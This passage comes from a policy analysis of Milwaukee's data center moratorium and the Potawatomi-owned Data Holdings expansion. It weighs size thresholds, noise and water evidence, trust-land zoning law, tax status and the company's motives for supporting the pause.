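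A data center's water meter also doesn't measure the water that power plants use to make its electricity. WisBusiness (2026) reported that Dave Strifling, who directs Marquette University's Water Law and Policy Initiative, argues that closed-loop cooling simply shifts water use to the power sector. UWM Center for Water Policy's *Professor Scanlan Featured in Milwaukee Journal Sentinel Article on Wisconsin Data Centers* makes a similar point about the electricity that closed-loop systems need. The amount of water depends on the power source, since solar panels and wind turbines use very little. A data center's power demand in megawatts is therefore a useful check on claims that it uses almost no water.

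### Thresholds and ways around them

Several governments combine floor area with power. Rush County defines its smallest category as less than 50,000 square feet "and/or" less than five megawatts. Data Holdings meets the area limit but, at its listed capacity, does not meet the power limit, so its category depends on whether the rule means "and" or "or". A clearer draft definition from the City of Tucson (2026) treats a data center as large if it has more than 25,000 square feet or uses more than 20 megawatts. But under that definition, Data Holdings would count as large and the Midtown facility would not, even though Midtown would have drawn more power.

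According to another City of Tucson fact sheet (2026), data centers over 50,000 square feet generally use enough energy to affect the local grid significantly. That may be true of most buildings, but much smaller data centers can need ten megawatts or more if they house AI equipment. A five-megawatt threshold would cover small data centers that a 20-megawatt threshold would miss.

Any threshold also gives developers a reason to stay just below it. At a Sheboygan council meeting in May, a speaker warned that a company could avoid that city's proposed moratorium by splitting a project into smaller pieces, using several parcels or calling the data center something else, according to FOX6's *Sheboygan data center moratorium considered; what you need to know*. The last has happened in Milwaukee, where the Midtown developer never used the words "data center" in its filing. Tucson's draft addresses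 splitting by adding together facilities on a contiguous site under the same controlling owner. Milwaukee's pause avoids the problem by having no threshold, but it also stops projects too small to matter much.

### What is known about local harm

The evidence that small data centers don't bother their neighbors is mostly a lack of complaints. Bauman has heard none about Data Holdings. Madison's staff found about ten properties that they believe contain data centers, and the city has received no complaints about them. But only three of those properties are mainly data centers, and each is smaller than 10,000 square feet.

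These cases are useful evidence, but they are weaker on exhaust than on noise, and they come mostly from buildings that predate dense AI equipment. The Midtown facility might have been the best local test of a small center that uses a lot of power. Its developer promised cooling units no louder than ordinary commercial ones and said the generators would run only in power failures, which overlooks the need to run them for testing. The developer dropped the project, so nobody can check how it would have performed.

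Jake Fortes, who lives 84 feet from a data center in Lowell, Massachusetts, told Newsweek that its surging noise can wake him at night and that generator tests send fumes toward nearby houses. The operator, Markley Group, is a colocation company like Data Holdings, so renting space to many customers does not guarantee quiet. This is one neighbor's account without sound readings, and it does not show how a 46,000-square-foot data center would affect people nearby.

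Complaints about the large Wisconsin campuses are better documented. Residents near Mount Pleasant sued Microsoft over noise in July, soon after the first center became fully operational, though their claims are still allegations. A member of the village's plan commission later added a condition asking the company to look at noise protection. The Port Washington campus has not opened, so the complaints Casey (2026) reports in *At Port Washington Forum, Data Center Developers Face Skeptical Neighbors* concern noise and light from construction.

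Research offers limited help with this question. João Ferreira of the University of Virginia told The Daily Reporter (2026) that much of the information about data centers, especially their water use, has not caught up with the projects now under way. The case for treating small centers more lightly is good on electricity and, with the right cooling, on water, but much weaker on noise and exhaust.

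The city could cheaply improve the evidence by measuring sound outside a few of its small data centers on a hot day, on a cold night and during a generator test. This would give planners measurements from the kind of data center Milwaukee is most likely to get. Urban Milwaukee reported that there are small data centers in downtown high-rises and in single-story buildings throughout the city, and Baxtel lists ten other sites within three miles of Data Holdings, several at one downtown address.

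## Whether the company's expansion plan fits its support for the pause

On 9 November, 27 days after the council approved the pause, Jannene reported that the Forest County Potawatomi Community had applied to enlarge its Data Holdings data center from 46,000 square feet to about 105,000. Ryan Brooks had testified in favor of the pause six weeks earlier, so it is fair to ask whether the company supported a rule for others that it expected to avoid.

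The moratorium already gave this site a way to proceed before Brooks testified, and the tribe is using it. The application therefore doesn't contradict anything Brooks is known to have said, but it does show that the pause did little to hinder the company.

### The dropped exemption

Alderman Robert Bauman was already a sponsor of the moratorium in July, when the City of Milwaukee (2026) listed it on a committee agenda. An amendment pending under his name by 17 September would have exempted the tribe's data centers on tribal land anywhere in the city. Jannene asked a Potawatomi representative about the amendment and got no immediate reply.

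Brooks testified on 28 September. By the time the zoning committee met on 6 October, the amendment had disappeared from the city's records, and Bauman argued instead that data centers should not all be treated alike, Jannene reported. It is unclear who wanted the exemption or why the amendment disappeared.

The amendment would have made little difference at the Highland Boulevard site because the draft moratorium already had an exception for planned developments that covered it. Exempting the site from the moratorium also would not have changed its zoning, so a large addition would presumably still have needed a council vote. The amendment mattered more for tribal land with ordinary zoning, where the tribe could have built under the old code while other developers waited.

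It could also have spared the city a legal dispute, because federal law generally keeps cities from zoning trust land. Jannene does not report that Bauman gave this reason.

The amendment was pending 11 days before the hearing, so Brooks may have expected the tribe to be exempt. But Morales reported the company's support on 22 October, at least 16 days after the amendment was dropped. This suggests the support did not depend on a special exemption, although by then the company could rely on the exemption for planned developments.

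### What the tribe wants to build

The addition would go immediately west of the existing building, on the lot that now holds solar panels. The tribe would move the panels to the roof. In the application, the tribe says it wants to expand tribal business to "diversify and generate revenue streams" for government services.

Brooks told Jannene that the company was in the early stages of exploring an expansion and that long-term planning had begun several years ago. The site's zoning history supports this, since the tribe was already considering how to develop the lot when it got permission for the solar panels in 2020, long before Alderwoman Marina Dimitrijevic proposed a pause in December 2025. The five-year permission for the panels has run out, so the tribe may have had to return to the council about this lot anyway.

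The building is also running out of room. During a tour, Brooks said only one server suite had any capacity left, according to Focal News' *Forest County Potawatomi Plans 25% Data Center Expansion in Milwaukee* (2026), an unsigned report dated 12 November. Brooks called it "the last available space" and gave that as the reason for discussing an expansion. This fits Brooks' prediction to Kirchen more than a year earlier that the building would probably fill within a year.

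The same report gives a different size for the project, saying the building would grow from 46,000 square feet to 59,000, an increase of roughly 25%. Jannene, describing the application, gives 59,000 square feet as the size of the addition alone. Jannene's figure is more reliable because it comes with a source and a matching total. Focal News does not cite the application for its number and may have mistaken the addition for the whole building.

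The larger figure, 105,000 square feet, would fit on the 2.46-acre property, which is about 107,000 square feet. A two-story building of that size would cover about half the land. However, Focal News' *Potawatomi-Backed Data Center Eyes Expansion in Concordia Despite Milwaukee's Moratorium* (2026) reports that a company spokesperson said the size and scope were not settled.

None of these reports gives the addition's expected electricity use. If the addition had the same capacity per square foot as the existing building, which is listed at 8.6 megawatts, the whole center could draw about 19.6 megawatts. That is about as much as 15,700 homes use and nearly the same as the figure for the center proposed in Johnson Creek, but only about 1% of the figure for Microsoft's Mount Pleasant campus. Dense AI equipment could raise the total.

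More computing would also mean more cooling equipment and probably more generators, on a site where houses stand 20 feet from the current building. Brooks told Focal News that the existing generators are indoors to limit noise and that the building has never needed them because it has never lost power. Staff still have to test them, so neighbors have probably heard them run. The spokesperson said the company would plan an expansion with the same approach to sustainability it took with the current building, which has closed-loop cooling.

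### The 60,000-square-foot threshold

Dimitrijevic's draft permanent rules would require a site-specific zoning change from the council for any data center over 60,000 square feet. Jannene pointed out that an addition of 59,000 square feet falls just below that limit if the city counts it separately. The result depends both on how the city counts and on which report has the size right:

| What 59,000 square feet refers to | If the city counts only the addition | If the city counts the whole building |
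|---|---|---|
| The addition, as Jannene reported | 59,000 square feet, in the middle tier | 105,000 square feet, in the top tier |
| The finished building, as Focal News reported | 13,000 square feet, in the lowest tier | 59,000 square feet, in the middle tier |

The tribe would gain little from a size just 1,000 square feet below a published limit, although the choice looks deliberate. The site already has its own planned development zoning, so a large addition needs the council's approval whatever its exact size, the same approval the draft requires for the largest centers. The draft's easier reviews are for land zoned Industrial Heavy, which this site is not.

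Staying under the limit could still help politically, since the tribe could tell the council that the addition was not in the largest category. It could also help legally if the final rules apply the tiers to planned developments. Or the number could reflect the lot and how many computer rooms the company needs. Jannene wrote that it was not clear whether the tribe had the draft rules in mind, and nothing reported since has settled it.

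### Why the city has a say over trust land

Local zoning does not normally apply to trust land. A federal rule, 25 CFR 1.4(a), exempts tribal property from state and local laws "limiting, zoning or otherwise governing" its use or development if the United States holds the property in trust and someone leases it from the tribe or uses it under an agreement with the tribe (CustomsMobile, *State and local regulation of the use of Indian property*).

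Under an exception in paragraph (b), the Secretary of the Interior can make local rules apply if that is in the tribe's best interest "in achieving the highest and best use" of the property, according to FindLaw's *State and local regulation of the use of Indian property*. The Secretary may consult the tribe and consider how nearby property is used.

The wording of paragraph (a) leaves some doubt about land that a tribe uses itself, without a lease. The Interior Department has described the principle more broadly. In a statement published by the Bureau of Indian Affairs, a department official named Joseph revoked a 1965 notice about the zoning of tribal land in Palm Springs, California. Joseph told the city's mayor it was "well-established" that state and local land use laws do not apply to trust land. The tribe would be mainly responsible for zoning decisions, but Joseph expected it to try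 to work out a plan that the city could also accept.

Milwaukee had an agreement with the Potawatomi before this land went into trust. The Department of the Interior's *Fee to Trust Reservation Status Request for the Forest County Potawatomi Community* (1990), a memo dated 10 July, approved trust status for the former Concordia campus, where the data center now stands, and for a second site in the Menomonee Valley. The memo mentions a "cooperation and jurisdictional agreement" that the tribe and a community school had signed with the city. Thompson (1990), then governor of Wisconsin, wrote two weeks later that Milwaukee had endorsed the tribe's request.

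This agreement may be why the campus follows city zoning, but the memo does not show that the tribe agreed to follow the zoning code, much less a moratorium that the city adopted 36 years later. The department discusses only section 3(b), and the concern was whether that clause interfered with the Secretary's power to end a lease on trust land. The text of the agreement would be the best evidence of whether the tribe agreed to follow the zoning code or a later moratorium.

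The city's authority may also come from the site's planned development zoning. Bauman told Focal News that the city had negotiated this zoning with the tribe long ago. By negotiating the zoning and then applying to amend it, the tribe has at least acted as though the zoning applies.

The tribe has sought city approval before. It obtained the 2020 amendment for the solar panels, and it took plans for a second casino hotel tower to the council's zoning committee, according to Urban Milwaukee's *Committee Approves Raft of Projects*. This record is good evidence that the tribe will go through the city's process, but weaker evidence that the city could stop it from building without approval. A federal court would probably have to decide that question, and nobody from the tribe or the company is reported to have suggested building without approval.

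### The site's tax position

Trust status also means the city would collect no ordinary property tax on the expansion, and Jannene reports no plan to extend the tribe's casino payment to the data center.

The city probably could not get around this by charging a fee. The Illinois State Bar Association's *Federal 7th Circuit Court* summarizes a case in which a village tried to charge the Oneida Tribe for managing storm water on trust land. The federal appeals court whose region includes Wisconsin held that the charges were too much like taxes for the village to impose. The casino payment shows that a tribe can still agree to pay, so the council could ask for a payment.

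The company also promotes a tax benefit to its customers. In a listing on Datacenters.com, another industry directory, Data Holdings advertises the lowest-cost power in Wisconsin and says that it uses power on trust land and is exempt from the state's sales and use tax. The listing gives no prices to support the lowest-cost claim, but the exemption could be a real advantage because electricity is one of a data center's largest expenses. A competitor of the same size on ordinary land would pay sales tax on its power as well as property tax on its building.

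The expansion's financial benefits would go mainly to the tribal government, which wants the revenue for its services and programs. That is a public purpose, though it does not help the city's budget. The council would have to weigh these benefits against any noise and exhaust, which would mostly affect the neighbors.

### Whether the pause holds back competitors

Data Holdings could benefit from the pause if it stops other companies from opening small data centers in Milwaukee. The moratorium has no minimum size, so it covers the kind of colocation center that would compete with Data Holdings for local customers. The company's building is nearly full, so it must expand to take on much new business. An expansion would be especially valuable if it opened while competitors were still waiting for permits.

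The size of this advantage depends on who can use the planned development route. Bauman told Focal News that the moratorium does not apply to properties that already have this zoning. If only those properties are exempt, the tribe has an option that most competitors lack. But Tanya Fonseca, the city's planning manager, has said that any developer can request a detailed planned development. In that case the tribe's head start is small, because creating one takes about as long as amending one, roughly three to three and a half months, and requires the same hearings, according to the City of Milwaukee's *Planned Development Districts*.

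The pause also leaves plenty of competition in place. Existing data centers nearby can keep renting out space, and competitors can build in the suburbs, where the city's moratorium does not apply. Customers can choose sites farther away, as the University of Wisconsin–Madison did when it chose a building 80 miles from its campus. No company is known to have been waiting to open a colocation center in Milwaukee when the pause began.

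The company may therefore have a commercial interest in the pause, but probably a modest one. No direct evidence shows that this interest led Brooks to testify. The company's reported statements don't mention competitors in the city, and the only outside companies Brooks is known to have named at the hearing were building campuses far too large to compete for the same small customers.

### Whether the company wants distance from hyperscalers

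The company's own statements suggest a different reason. Brooks told the City Plan Commission in September that Data Holdings was not a hyperscaler, and made the same point about the expansion to Jannene in November. A spokesperson told Focal News that the expansion would enlarge an "existing, modestly sized data center". The company described itself this way both before and after its application became public.

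Supporting the pause also makes sense as a strategy, because a company that plans to ask the council for permission to double its building has good reason to show that it shares the public's concerns about very large data centers. It gave Brooks a chance to do that before the council saw the application. But it is unclear whether Brooks expected to file so soon, or whether the commission heard about a possible expansion at the September hearing. If the commission did not, some residents who heard Brooks support the pause could reasonably feel that they were missing an important fact.

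This explanation has a weakness, since the moratorium treats small and very large data centers alike. A company that mainly wanted the city to distinguish between them could have asked for a pause only on data centers above a minimum size, like those Seattle and Madison had already adopted. Brooks may have thought the distinction fit better in the permanent rules, or may not have wanted to complicate a measure the public supported.

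The description will also be less convincing if the building grows. At 105,000 square feet, it would be slightly larger than the Johnson Creek center, which drew opposition from residents even though it is not a hyperscale project. Brooks would still be right that the building was not hyperscale under a definition like Little Rock's, but people could dispute whether it was still small for a city neighborhood.

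The best documented explanation for Data Holdings' support is that it wants to set itself apart from hyperscalers. This explanation is based on repeated statements by company representatives, whereas the competitive motive is inferred from what the company stands to gain. Both could be true, since a good reputation with the council would also help the company expand ahead of competitors.

### Whether the company is accepting public review

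A more favorable view is that Data Holdings supports public review of data centers and is now going through that review itself. Dimitrijevic wanted residents to know about a project and its likely effects before the city approves it. The planned development process provides much of that information through public plans and hearings before a council vote. Federal law would not normally subject trust land to city zoning, so the tribe's decision to apply could also be a sign of cooperation.

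But the tribe may not have had much choice. If the 1990 agreement or the site's existing zoning binds the tribe, the rules require the application. The site needed council approval for a major addition before the moratorium and still does. The application is therefore weak evidence of whether the company would have accepted a stricter process.

The spokesperson also stopped short of plainly accepting the pause, telling Focal News that the company was working with the city "to understand how the moratorium applies to the site". The company may simply have had a question about procedure, because published descriptions of the planned development exception differ. It may also have wanted to keep open an argument that the moratorium does not apply to trust land.

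The detailed plans will be a better test of the company's attitude. The company could provide measurements of its building's current noise, along with the peak electricity demand and generator capacity it expects after the expansion. City staff proposed a sound study and limits on power and generator use for the much smaller Midtown facility, which gives the council a local example to follow. If the company offered similar commitments before anyone demanded them, it would have a strong case that it supports public review.

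The City of Milwaukee says minor modifications to a detailed planned development need the same approvals as other changes but no formal public hearings. An addition larger than the original building should not qualify as minor, and Jannene reported that the tribe is seeking an amendment, which requires hearings.

### Where the application stands

The Department of City Development has confirmed that it received the application. City records show that it was also referred to the council's Zoning, Neighborhoods and Development Committee, Focal News reported on 10 November. The tribe still has to submit full development plans and a written explanation of the project, so the referral does not mean that the committee is ready to vote. As of the latest reports available in early December 2026, all from mid-November or before, the city had not scheduled a hearing.

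Once the plans are complete, the application still needs hearings before the City Plan Commission and the zoning committee, then approval by the full council. Bauman, who represents the area and lives nearby, told Focal News that the building "completely blends in with the neighborhood".

Brooks said on 9 November that specific plans were still several months away. If the tribe submits them in March 2027 and the review takes the usual three to three and a half months, the council could vote in June or early July, while the pause is still in force. If the plans arrive after early July, the vote will probably come after the pause is due to expire in mid-October.

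By then the permanent rules may be in place. An applicant in Wisconsin can usually rely on the rules in force at the time of filing, which could be a reason to apply before the plans are ready. That protection may help less here, because the tribe is asking the council to change the site's zoning and the council is free to refuse.
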